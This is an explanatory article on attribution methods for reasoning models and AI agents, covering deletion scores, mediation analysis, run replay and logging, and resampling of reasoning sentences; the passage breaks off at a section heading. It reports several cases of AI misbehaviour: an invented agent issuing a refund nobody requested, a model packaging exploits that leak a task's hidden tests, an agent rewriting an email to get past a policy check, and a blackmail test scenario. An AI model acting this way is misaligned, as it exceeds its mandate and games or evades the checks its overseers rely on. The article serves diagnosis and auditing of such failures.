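# Attributing the behaviour of reasoning models and AI agents: methods and open problems

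## What attribution means when a model acts in many steps

In the study of language models, attribution means working out which earlier things produced a given output. When a model answers a question in one go, the few candidates are the words of the question and the parts of the network that processed them. Two newer kinds of system, reasoning models and agents, produce a much longer history to search. A reasoning model writes a long text for itself, called its chain of thought, before it answers. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it calls a tool, such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the result and picks its next action. The target is the answer, action or failure that somebody wants explained, and it may come after many thousands of words, many of them written by the model itself.

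Much of the work on agents has studied failed runs, where a crash or a wrong answer shows that something needs explaining. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Why Behind the Action* that this leaves out a large class of behaviour, in which nothing breaks but the agent does something its operator would not have wanted.

### How a model produces text, and how an agent acts

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then either picks the most probable token or samples, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

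Within a round, the network keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. Researchers call this vector, as it passes from layer to layer, the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly adapted,

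$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}, \qquad z = W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_L), \qquad P(\text{next token is } v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}.$$

Here $h_L$ is the vector after the last layer, $\operatorname{LN}$ rescales it, and the matrix $W_U$ turns the result into $z$, a list with one score (a logit) per vocabulary token. The last formula, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

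Attention works only backwards, so only the last position has access to the whole text. The network's weights and the text so far determine the probabilities for the next token, and chance enters only when the program draws a token. Only the text and some stored intermediate values carry over from one token to the next, and those values can be recomputed from the text. Anyone with the weights and the complete text can therefore recompute any moment of a run, up to small numerical differences between machines.

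A chain of thought is ordinary output of this process. Once the model has written that a parcel is three days late, that sentence is input to every later token. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) defines the chain as a question followed by steps, $R = [Q, r_1, \ldots, r_N]$, leading to an answer $A$. Sampling different tokens at any step turns the chain into a tree of alternatives. Testers can see how much the intermediate text contributes by forbidding it. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models such as GPT-5.5 that had to answer at once were right half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes.

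A tool call is also text. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance the name of a function and an order number. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, recognises the format, runs the function and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system built around a language model, with memory, tools and an action-feedback loop. The explanation for what an agent did sometimes lies outside the model, for example when a retrieval program fetches the wrong note from memory.

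### A refund nobody asked for

This invented example is closely modelled on an illustration by Qian and colleagues. A customer writes to an online shop's customer-service agent that an order is late and asks where it is. The agent reads a stored memory, looks up the order, reasons, and issues a refund that the customer never requested.

| Symbol | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| $o_0$ | instructions and user message | The shop's rules for the agent; the customer's question about order 4417 |
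| $a_0$ | tool call | A request to the memory store for notes on late orders |
| $o_1$ | memory | A note that customers with late parcels gave top ratings after a refund |
| $a_1$ | tool call | A request to the order system for the status of order 4417 |
| $o_2$ | tool result | Parcel held at a depot, delivery expected on Thursday, price 60 euros |
| $a_2$ | reasoning | The parcel is late and refunds have pleased customers in such cases, so a refund is the best course |
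| $a_3$ | tool call, the target | A refund of 60 euros for order 4417 |

The model receives no outside input between the reasoning and the refund, so $o_3$ is empty. No step fails, and the customer may well be pleased, but the shop has lost 60 euros over a question about a delivery date.

The symbols follow Qian and colleagues. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and produces an action $a_t$, and reasoning counts as an action. The history at that point is everything so far, and the model draws the action from its policy, the rule that gives each history a probability distribution over next actions:

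$$H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. An action usually consists of many tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs, each computed with the earlier ones in place. The full ordered record is the trajectory. A history unit is any piece of it that can receive credit: a message, a tool result, a single sentence. (Qian and colleagues say "component", a word that other researchers use for parts of the network, such as an attention head.) *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) treats the task as a ranking problem: put the earlier pieces in order of their contribution to the target.

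A run of seven entries is very short. The usual measure for longer runs is the 50% time horizon from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a series of measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. After METR's update of November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported tasks of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure how hard a task is, and agents usually finish faster than people do, so the figures are only a loose guide to the number of steps.

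### Several true answers to "why"

Why did the agent issue the refund? Each of the following could be correct, and several could be correct at once.

- A sentence in the prompt. The shop's rules may tell the agent to leave every customer satisfied, and without that line the refund might hardly ever happen.
- A reasoning step, here the conclusion that a refund is the best course.
- A tool result or a memory. In the original case Qian and colleagues trace the refund to a memory of high scores for earlier refunds.
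- An internal feature, meaning a pattern in the network's own numbers that is active when, say, the text concerns an unhappy customer.
- An agent in a team. If one agent looks up orders and another decides what to do, the cause may be a misleading message from the agent that did the lookup.
- The training signal. If training rewarded replies that customers liked, it made refunds more likely long before this customer wrote in.

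These answers are compatible. Training explains why the model responds to a note about top ratings as it does, and the note explains why that response occurred on this occasion. Someone who can edit the memory store but cannot retrain the model can act only on the explanation involving the note.

Even a question about the trajectory alone can be too coarse. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that one action may contain several decisions, each based on different parts of the history. The refund call contains at least three. The decision to give a refund comes from the memory and the reasoning, the order number from the customer's message, and the amount from the order record. Even an accurate method will miss most of this if it returns only the single most important piece of history.

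### Attribution for a single prediction

Suppose a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". To find out which words mattered, delete one and measure how far the probability falls:

$$s(w) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \setminus w),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $x \setminus w$ the input without the word $w$. Deleting "France" should cost a great deal, and deleting "The" very little. This is the leave-one-out score. Qian and colleagues use it with sentences in place of words and an agent's action in place of "Paris".

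Even here, the score understates the influence of information that appears twice in a prompt, because deleting either copy changes little and both copies score near zero. Shapley values, a method from game theory, address this by averaging a piece's contribution over all subsets of the other pieces. Calculating them exactly for $n$ pieces takes $2^n$ evaluations, which is more than a billion for 30 pieces.

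Deletion treats the network as a black box, but attribution can also use the network's internals, because the layers add their outputs together. The logit of a word is the final vector multiplied by that word's column in the unembedding matrix. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this to split each attention block's contribution to the logit into shares, one per input token.

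All of these calculations assume that the input is complete before the model starts and that the model's actions cannot change it.

### Why many steps are harder

An agent's input is largely its own earlier output. In the refund run, the note about top ratings appears in $o_1$, and the model paraphrases it in its reasoning $a_2$. If we delete the note but keep the reasoning, the refund remains almost certain, because the reasoning still contains the conclusion that a refund is the best course. The leave-one-out score therefore gives all the credit to the reasoning and none to the memory. Zhu and colleagues describe the same pattern in failures: an error at step $t$ constrains the reasoning at $t+2$, influences the choice of tool at $t+4$ and shows up as a failure only at $t+7$. An explanation of step $t+7$ can be correct but useless to an engineer who has to fix the error at step $t$.

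The recorded run is also only one of many that the model could have produced. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought is an inadequate basis for causal claims, since the model defines a distribution of chains for the same prompt. In METR's data on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When the agent fails a task with mixed results, the failure is partly due to chance, so an attribution can explain only the probability of failure. Estimating that probability requires resampling many continuations from the same point.

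Sampling also limits a standard shortcut, the gradient, which many attribution methods for single predictions use to measure how an output responds to a tiny change in the input. A sampled token is one item from a list, and no tiny change turns it into another. A gradient can still relate the refund's probability to each word already on the record, but it cannot trace the memory's effect through the reasoning it led the model to write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in March 2026 slides for *Thought Branches*, list this among five reasons why reasoning models are difficult to interpret. Another is that it is unclear whether the right unit of analysis is the token, the sentence or the whole step. They settle on sentences.

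A deleted idea can also come back. Suppose an experimenter removes the sentence about pleased customers from the reasoning and lets the model continue. The memory is still there, so the model may write much the same sentence two lines later and issue the refund as before. If the experimenter compares only the outcomes, the idea looks unimportant, even though it returned to the reasoning. Macar and colleagues report that reasoning models often regenerate key ideas, and they count how many interventions it takes before the content stops reappearing.

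Finally, tools and people respond to what the agent does. If the agent had sent the order system a different query at $a_1$, the record would not contain the reply. Someone would have to rerun the order system in the state it was in that day or make up a plausible reply, and rerunning a real refund would move money again. Some actions also make sense only once the response is known. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. The text before such a submission only partly explains it. A full explanation also has to include what came back and how later steps used it.

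Zhu and colleagues also object to Shapley values, arguing that most subsets of an agent's parts make no sense because an agent without perception has nothing to plan with. This objection is convincing for the modules of a system but weaker for the pieces of a transcript, since the model will return a probability for any subset of sentences. However, removing sentences can leave a text that no run would have produced, such as a record with an order status but no request for it, and the model's response to that text may be a poor guide to the real run.

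### Direct and total effect

When an influence passes through intermediate steps, the question "how much did the memory matter?" has two answers. Causal mediation analysis, the study of how a cause works through the things it changes, distinguishes between them. Let $m$ be the note about top ratings, $m'$ a neutral note in its place (on opening hours, say), $r$ everything on the record between the note and the refund, and $Y$ the refund.

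The total effect is the change in the refund's probability when the experimenter swaps the note and lets the run continue afresh. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter swaps the note and keeps the later text exactly as it stands:

$$\text{TE} = P(Y \mid m) - P(Y \mid m'), \qquad \text{DE}(r) = P(Y \mid m, r) - P(Y \mid m', r).$$

The total and direct effects can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 100 fresh continuations after the real note, 60 end in a refund, compared with 5 of 100 after the neutral note, so the total effect is 55 percentage points. With the recorded reasoning in place, however, the probability of a refund is 97% with the real note and 95% with the neutral one, a direct effect of 2 points. An analyst who edits the finished transcript will report that the memory hardly mattered, while a colleague who reruns the agent from the memory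 onwards will report that it was decisive. Both are correct, because they are measuring different effects. A shop that wants to prevent such refunds needs the total effect, because removing the note from the memory store changes everything that comes after it. The direct effect measures only whether the note itself still made a difference at the moment of the refund, beyond the conclusions already in the recorded reasoning.

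The direct effect also depends on which later text stays fixed. The recorded reasoning already favours a refund and leaves the note little to add. Had the reasoning only listed the options and stopped, the same note might have had a large direct effect. Averaging removes this dependence on one particular text. Write $R(m)$ for the distribution of later texts that follow the note $m$. Then

$$\text{TE} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{r \sim R(m)}\big[P(Y \mid m, r) - P(Y \mid m', r)\big]}_{\text{average direct effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{r \sim R(m)}\,P(Y \mid m', r) - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim R(m')}\,P(Y \mid m', r)}_{\text{indirect effect}}.$$

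The indirect effect is what the changed later text achieves when the note itself is gone.

In studies of people, this split is hard to estimate because researchers can rarely set the intermediate step directly. With a language model, they can insert any text they like. Macar and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions, using a model's chains of thought that never mentioned a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They moved the opening sentences of each chain to the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 answers from there. Across 40 questions, the more of the chain they carried over, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, so in most of these chains no single sentence carried the influence, and a method that attributes the influence to one sentence would have misled its user.

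## Stating the question and recording the run

An analyst who wants to explain the refund has to settle five things before computing any score: what needs explaining, which parts of the history can receive credit, what the agent might have done instead, whether a cause has to be necessary or sufficient, and whether the explanation covers this one run or the runs the agent tends to produce. Each choice changes the answer, and together they determine what the log has to contain, so someone has to make them before the agent runs.

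### The target and the unit

"The agent issued a refund" can mean the exact text of the tool call, any call that refunds this order, or 60 euros leaving the account. The exact text is the easiest to score because the model assigns it a probability. But with that target, a rerun that refunds the same order in slightly different words counts as a different action. A target as broad as "the run went wrong" lumps together runs that failed for unrelated reasons.

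Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, measured how much this matters on synthetic financial tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled faulty data records, it reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first also called the tool that alerts a human. The alert needs an explanation even though the decision never varied. The surrounding program also filled in "quarantine" by default whenever it found no valid decision in the model's output, and the logs do not mark those cases, so an analyst could end up explaining a decision that the model never made. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, recommends detecting the target with a fixed rule, because using a language model to judge outcomes adds errors.

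The unit of attribution can be a token, a sentence, a step or a whole agent. Tokens suit a copied order number, but they split an argument into fragments. Sentences usually hold one claim each. Steps correspond to entries in the log, and agents to the parts of a team that an engineer can replace. If a unit is too coarse, such as the whole system prompt, every question about policy has the same answer. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* therefore splits policies into clauses. Scores for one unit also can't be applied to another without care. On a set of failed multi-agent runs, that paper's step-level scores identified the responsible agent 46% of the time, and 52% when summed by agent.

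Zhu and colleagues argue for explaining the whole system. Nobody can compare the explanations of separate modules, because they take different forms: highlighted pixels from a vision module, attention weights from the language model, a list of executed actions from the tools. A production system also serves many users at once, so one failure can leave thousands of these explanations and no way to tell which request each belongs to. Zhu and colleagues would judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, but they offer no experiment to support their argument. An analyst can remove part of the difficulty by changing one module at a time, rerunning the system and measuring the refund's probability, which puts all the effects in the same unit. The effects still may not add up, because the modules depend on each other.

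### Refund rather than what?

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) builds on a finding from cognitive science that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. If a model reads a letter and predicts that a family will travel "by train" and not "on foot", a good explanation is that the letter mentions a meeting at the station. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Without a stated alternative, a standard gradient method usually gives most credit to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which does not explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking", because all three fit after it equally well.

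Each of the three decisions inside the refund call needs its own contrast: a refund rather than a reply with the delivery date, 60 euros rather than 10, and order 4417 rather than another order.

The leave-one-out score becomes contrastive if it compares the action $a$ with an alternative $\bar a$:

$$s(h) = \log\frac{p(a \mid H)}{p(\bar a \mid H)} - \log\frac{p(a \mid H \setminus h)}{p(\bar a \mid H \setminus h)}.$$

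A history unit $h$ that makes both actions more likely by the same factor now scores zero. For example, the instruction on how to format tool calls matters a great deal for "refund" alone but hardly at all for "refund rather than voucher". The alternative $\bar a$ should be an action the agent might plausibly have taken. If $\bar a$ is closing the customer's account, almost everything in the history favours the refund, so we learn little from the ranking.

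### One cancellation, two correct answers

*Auditing Agent Actions* defines this as a task whose input is a history $H$, an action $a^\star$ and a question $q$ in ordinary language. Each unit of the history has a role that depends on $q$. A source is a unit where the basis that $q$ concerns first takes effect. An intermediate unit comes later and carries, transforms or applies that basis on the way to the action. All other units are irrelevant to $q$, even if they mattered for something else.

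In one of the paper's transcripts, an airline agent cancels reservation 3RK2T9. The paper annotates the question about policy; the last column applies the same definitions to the reservation number.

| History unit | Which policy governed the cancellation? | Where did the reservation number come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy clause: get an explicit yes before changing a booking | Source | Irrelevant |
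| Customer gives user ID and reservation number | Irrelevant | Source |
| Agent names the reservation and asks for a yes | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Customer says yes and repeats the number | Intermediate | Intermediate |

Even a precise question can have more than one plausible answer. Reviewers flagged 246 of the benchmark's 1,396 items (17.6%), all because another source was also plausible, and then had to agree on one.

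These roles describe the visible basis of an action, which the paper distinguishes from the action's cause inside the model. An auditor checking compliance needs the visible basis, which here is that the clause required confirmation and the customer gave it. But the model may have learned in training to ask for confirmation, and might have asked without the clause. Testing that requires deleting the clause and running the agent again. The paper also warns that a trace does not establish which person is responsible.

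### Necessary or sufficient, once or usually

A history unit is necessary if the target becomes much less likely without it. It is sufficient if adding it to a history that did not lead to the target makes the target likely. A shop that wants to stop the refunds needs to find a necessary cause. If it wants to know whether the same note will cause trouble in another agent's memory, it has to test sufficiency by inserting the note there. If the note and the rule about satisfied customers would each produce the refund alone, both are sufficient and neither is necessary. Deleting only one of them then changes little, as when a prompt contains the same information twice.

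*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a test close to necessity. A step in a failed run counts as responsible if replacing it and rerunning everything after it makes the run succeed. A language model proposes several corrections for each step, and only one has to work. Each extra proposal therefore makes the test easier to pass, and a clever correction may make the run succeed even if the step it replaces contained no error.

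Testing steps one at a time doesn't work when causes act only together. Shah constructs a run that fails only if two steps both go wrong, with a total effect of 0.91. This corresponds to each step having a 0.3 probability of going wrong when the model redraws it, since $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$. Redrawing one step while the other stays wrong cuts the failure rate from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Adding this effect for both steps gives 1.4, which exceeds the total effect. If the other step is redrawn as well, restoring one error raises the failure rate only from 0.09 to 0.3, an effect of 0.21. The Shapley value averages 0.7 and 0.21 to give each step 0.455. Shah's estimator returned 0.44 and 0.45.

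Whether to explain one run or the distribution of runs depends on who is asking. A customer's complaint concerns one run, while an engineer wants to know how often a change prevents the failure. The common mistake is to edit something, rerun the agent once and attribute the new outcome to the edit. Luan, Yu and colleagues (*Repair or Resample?*, 2026) reran 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems without changing anything, at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from sampling. The same failure recurred only 68% of the time. A few reruns can still miss variation. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent that gives one of two answers with probability 0.9 will give the same answer in all of three runs 73% of the time, but in all of eight runs only 43% of the time.

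### What the log has to contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a log that shows a database call but neither the query nor the returned data. The auditor knows that the call took place and cannot reconstruct it. They also show that a single missing field can make a whole class of questions undecidable, however many events the log holds. A replay needs at least the following:

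- The exact text of every request to the model, including tool definitions and inserted memories. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each response under a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole request, so that a replay reuses it only when the request is identical.
- The sampling settings that the program actually sent. Khatchadourian's logs gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had left the temperature out. OpenAI's reasoning guide lists effort settings from "none" to "max", depending on the model, which affect how much it reasons.
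- The model version. Hosted models drift, so running a prompt again next month is a new experiment, as *NovaFabric* (2026), the documentation of a recorder for agents, points out.
- The arguments, result and errors of every tool call, with retries and approvals as separate entries. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent whose email a policy check blocks; it rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log has only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent worked around the policy.
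- The state of the memory store, and which notes the agent retrieved. Zhu and colleagues name this as a gap in current tools.
- A snapshot of the environment: files, databases, clocks and random number generators. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, replay a call from its recorded input and output, which is faithful only if the output depends on nothing else.

Recording takes little time. Chawla and Koul measured a median of 23 microseconds per recorded call, though on six small incidents with simulated models. Privacy is probably the larger problem, since a full log copies any personal data in the prompts.

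### Running it again

Luan and colleagues' system restarts the agents and intercepts each call to a model or tool. It returns the recorded result if the request matches the log and stops the replay otherwise. At the chosen step, it applies the edit and runs all later steps live. This raised the share of reruns that reproduced the original failure from 68% to 81%. In other tools, "replay" has a looser meaning. *NovaFabric*'s "exact" mode only checks whether the log would permit an exact replay, without running anything. In its experimental intervention mode, an edited tool result changes the output file but never reaches the agent, so the mode cannot show how the agent would have reacted.

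A snapshot can match the original state by hash and still omit something that changes the run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then ran a fixed script from each, with no language model involved. The restored copies matched the originals by hash and agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they diverged from the live run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position in the stream of random numbers, and saving it removed every divergence. The final grade never changed, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. Whether such differences affect a real model's behaviour has not been measured.

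Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report, with every attribution, how often an unedited replay agrees with the original run. How much agreement is needed depends on the question. A claim about one run requires an exact replay, whereas a claim about probabilities requires only that restored runs have the same distribution of outcomes as live ones. Hosted models often can't be replayed exactly. Shah notes that their output varies even at temperature 0, partly because the provider processes different numbers of requests together, while a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly.

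The environment must also match the history. If the refund has already gone out and the analyst deletes it from the history, the order system will still show a refund that the agent has no record of. To measure the refund's total effect on later steps, the analyst has to restart the run from a point before the refund.

### What providers show of the reasoning

Analysts can't see the raw chain of thought of most hosted reasoning models. Anthropic's API documentation states that the text returned in a thinking block is a summary, never the raw chain, and that many models return no text there by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written about o3 and o4-mini, also says users can get only summaries. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do output the raw chain. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says developers should keep the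 reasoning between tool calls, then drop it from later turns once the model has given a final answer. A log of everything the model wrote therefore doesn't show which of that text was in its context at a given step.

Without the raw chain, an analyst cannot delete or replace one of its sentences, or resample from the middle of it. Making these changes to the summary would test a different text. Computing gradients and studying internal features require the model's weights. An analyst who lacks the weights can get the exact probability of a recorded action only if the provider returns it, but can estimate it by sampling many actions. A small open model can sometimes stand in for the hidden one when the task is to rank history units.

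The table assumes a complete log. "API" means a hosted model that accepts edited inputs but hides its raw reasoning, and "weights" means a model the analyst can run locally.

| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | What happened, and in what order? Which clause, message or result is the visible basis of the action? | Would the agent have acted differently without the note? |
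| API | How often does the refund follow with the note and without it? With simulated tools, how do later steps change? | Which sentence of the reasoning mattered? What happened inside the model? |
| Weights | How probable was this exact action, and how does each history unit change that? Which reasoning sentences and internal features matter? | How would the real tools have answered a different request? |
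| Weights and replayable environment | What is the total effect of a memory, message or step on the rest of the run? Does the original run replay exactly? | How would a real customer have replied? Which training data produced the tendency? |

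## Measuring which reasoning steps change the answer

An analyst who can run a reasoning model locally can test a sentence in its chain of thought by cutting the chain just before that sentence and letting the model write the rest again. A single new continuation may differ by chance, so the analyst samples many, called rollouts, from the same point and counts how often each answer comes up. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) turned this method, called resampling, into a score for single sentences.

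### The procedure

Take a chain of sentences $S_1, \ldots, S_M$ that ends in an answer. To score sentence $S_i$:

1. Keep the question and everything up to $S_{i-1}$, and sample about 100 rollouts from there, each through to a final answer. Each rollout begins with some replacement sentence $T_i$.
2. Discard the rollouts whose $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$. Bogdan and colleagues compare the two sentences with an embedding model, a small network that turns sentences into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. They keep a rollout only if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below 0.8, the median in their data.
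3. Sample another 100 rollouts from just after $S_i$, to see what happens when the sentence stays. The analyst needs these anyway to score $S_{i+1}$, so each cut has to be sampled only once.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

The comparison in step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Write $p'(a)$ for the share of answer $a$ among the rollouts with a different sentence, and $p(a)$ for its share when $S_i$ stays. The counterfactual importance of $S_i$ is

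$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big] = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose that in the refund run $S_i$ is the sentence concluding that a refund is the best course. The analyst stops each rollout at the agent's next action, so no money moves. With the sentence in place, 80 of 100 rollouts request a refund and 20 send a reply. With a different sentence, the split is 50/50. Then

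$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx -0.235 + 0.458 \approx 0.22 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. A score of zero would mean that the sentence made no difference. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.19, so scores are comparable only if everyone keeps the same order.

The number doesn't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the refund rate. A sentence that lowered it from 50% to 20% would also score 0.22, so the analyst should report the percentages next to the score. For yes-or-no decisions, Macar and colleagues use the difference in percentage points instead.

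Sampling noise also pushes the score up, because a KL divergence can't be negative. If a sentence has no effect and the analyst compares 50 rollouts with 100 on a question with two possible answers, the expected score is about 0.015 nats rather than zero. It grows with the number of possible answers. The formula also divides by zero if some answer appears without the sentence but never with it. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a small number to every answer's count.

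Counterfactual importance measures a total effect because the model rewrites everything after the cut. The model also generates the replacement, so the edit is on-policy, meaning the model could plausibly have written that text at that point. A handwritten sentence is off-policy. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern into reasoning chains about a difficult decision, sentences resampled from the model changed the outcome much more than handwritten ones, which had little effect. The advantage of resampling is less clear in mathematics. On problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, handwritten insertions changed the model's plan 65% of the time and resampled ones 55%.

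### Forcing an early answer

Before *Thought Anchors*, researchers often used a test that takes much less compute. The experimenter interrupts the model after a sentence, appends something like "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's answer. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of forced answers just before and just after it.

This test underrates planning steps because it stops the model before it can carry out the plan. For example, a model might decide to solve a problem by a longer but safer method, then carry it out over twenty sentences. Right after the decision, the model has calculated nothing, so a forced answer is no better than before and the decision scores near zero. The calculation at the end gets the credit, although it was almost certain to follow once the model had chosen the method.

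Bogdan and colleagues compared the two scores on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and chose 10 difficult ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect reasoning chain. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They used GPT-4o to label each sentence by its function. About a third were calculations, 16% stated a plan, and 14% expressed doubt or backtracked.

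Calculations scored highest under forced answering. Under resampling, planning and backtracking sentences scored highest, while calculations and recalled facts scored low. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

Both rankings can be right, because forced answering shows when the model has what it needs to produce its answer, while resampling shows where the run could have taken a different course. Someone debugging a wrong answer usually needs the resampling ranking, because correcting a calculation does little good if the plan was bad.

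Noise can't explain why calculations rank low. Their scores are noisier because fewer of their replacements have a different meaning, but noise raises a KL divergence. The choice of problems is a bigger limitation. The model's answers varied between runs on all ten, and those are the problems where the choice of plan has room to affect the answer. The scores are also averages over categories, so a single arithmetic error can still determine a run's answer.

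### Twenty bits or nineteen

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. The quick method of counting four bits for each of the five digits gives 20, which is one too many because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

In the recorded chain, the model arrives at 20 bits in sentence 8 and repeats it in sentence 11. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of rollouts that end in the correct answer falls steadily. In sentence 13, the model suggests calculating the number's decimal value and working out how many bits that needs. The share of correct rollouts jumps, and this sentence has the highest counterfactual importance in the chain. The model then finds that the number is 419,430, which lies between $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ and $2^{19} = 524{,}288$, so it takes 19 bits. The model notices the conflict with its earlier answer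 of 20, checks its arithmetic, and only in sentence 66 suggests leading zeros as the reason.

Forced answering misses sentence 13 altogether. At that point the only calculation on the page is the one that gives 20.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote at position 13 in other rollouts. Two led to the correct answer, but one of those proposes converting the number to decimal first, which restates the original idea, so a good similarity filter would discard it. Three of the remaining four led to a wrong answer. Two of these started converting digit by digit, and the third only proposed to think about the conversion. Five examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that without the filter, the same idea would count both for and against the original sentence.

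Bogdan and colleagues also use the same rollouts to measure how one sentence affects a later one. They take the probability that a sentence like the later one appears when $S_i$ is kept, and subtract the probability that it appears when $S_i$ is replaced by a different sentence. In another chain, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s there are in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It gets 187 minus 98, or 89, and remarks that this seems a large difference. That remark raised the probability of each of five later checking sentences by 25 to 32 percentage points. The checks didn't correct the answer, which should be 90 because the model had missed one of the 4s in the units place.

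### When a removed idea comes back

Sentence 12 of the base-16 chain already says that the model should check its answer, perhaps by converting the number. Sentence 12 remains when the analyst cuts the chain before sentence 13, so a rollout may begin with something vague, propose the decimal conversion two sentences later, and end at 19 bits. The filter counts this as a rollout without the idea because it compares only the sentence at the cut.

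As in the refund run, the idea returns because its source is still in the text. Reasoning models also often repeat themselves. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, across three open models and five benchmarks, 84 to 89% of rollouts proposed only one distinct answer but proposed it five to nine times on average before stopping. Deleting one of those statements leaves several others.

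Macar and colleagues therefore keep removing the idea until it stops reappearing. They resample from the position of $S_i$ and find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to $S_i$. If the similarity is above the threshold, they cut the text at that sentence and resample again. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. An incidental remark may disappear after one round, while a plan that the whole prompt suggests can return many times.

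They also define a stricter score, which they call counterfactual++ importance. It uses only the rollouts in which nothing similar to $S_i$ appears anywhere after the cut:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big].$$

For example, suppose 80% of rollouts are correct when the sentence stays. Of 50 rollouts that begin differently, the idea returns in 30, and 24 of those are correct. In the other 20 it never returns, and 2 are correct. The ordinary score compares 80% with the 52% correct across all 50 rollouts, which gives 0.20 nats. The stricter score compares 80% with the 10% correct among the 20 where the idea never returns, which gives 1.15 nats.

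In their main experiment, a scenario in which a model may resort to blackmail, the ordinary score was roughly the same for every category of sentence, while the stricter score was highest for planning sentences. But the stricter score has its own bias. Rollouts that stop early are more likely to be among those in which an idea never returns, because they have fewer sentences in which it could. If these rollouts are also more often wrong, some of the fall from 80% to 10% is due to stopping early rather than to the missing idea. Comparing rollouts of similar length would be a simple way to check this.

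### What it costs

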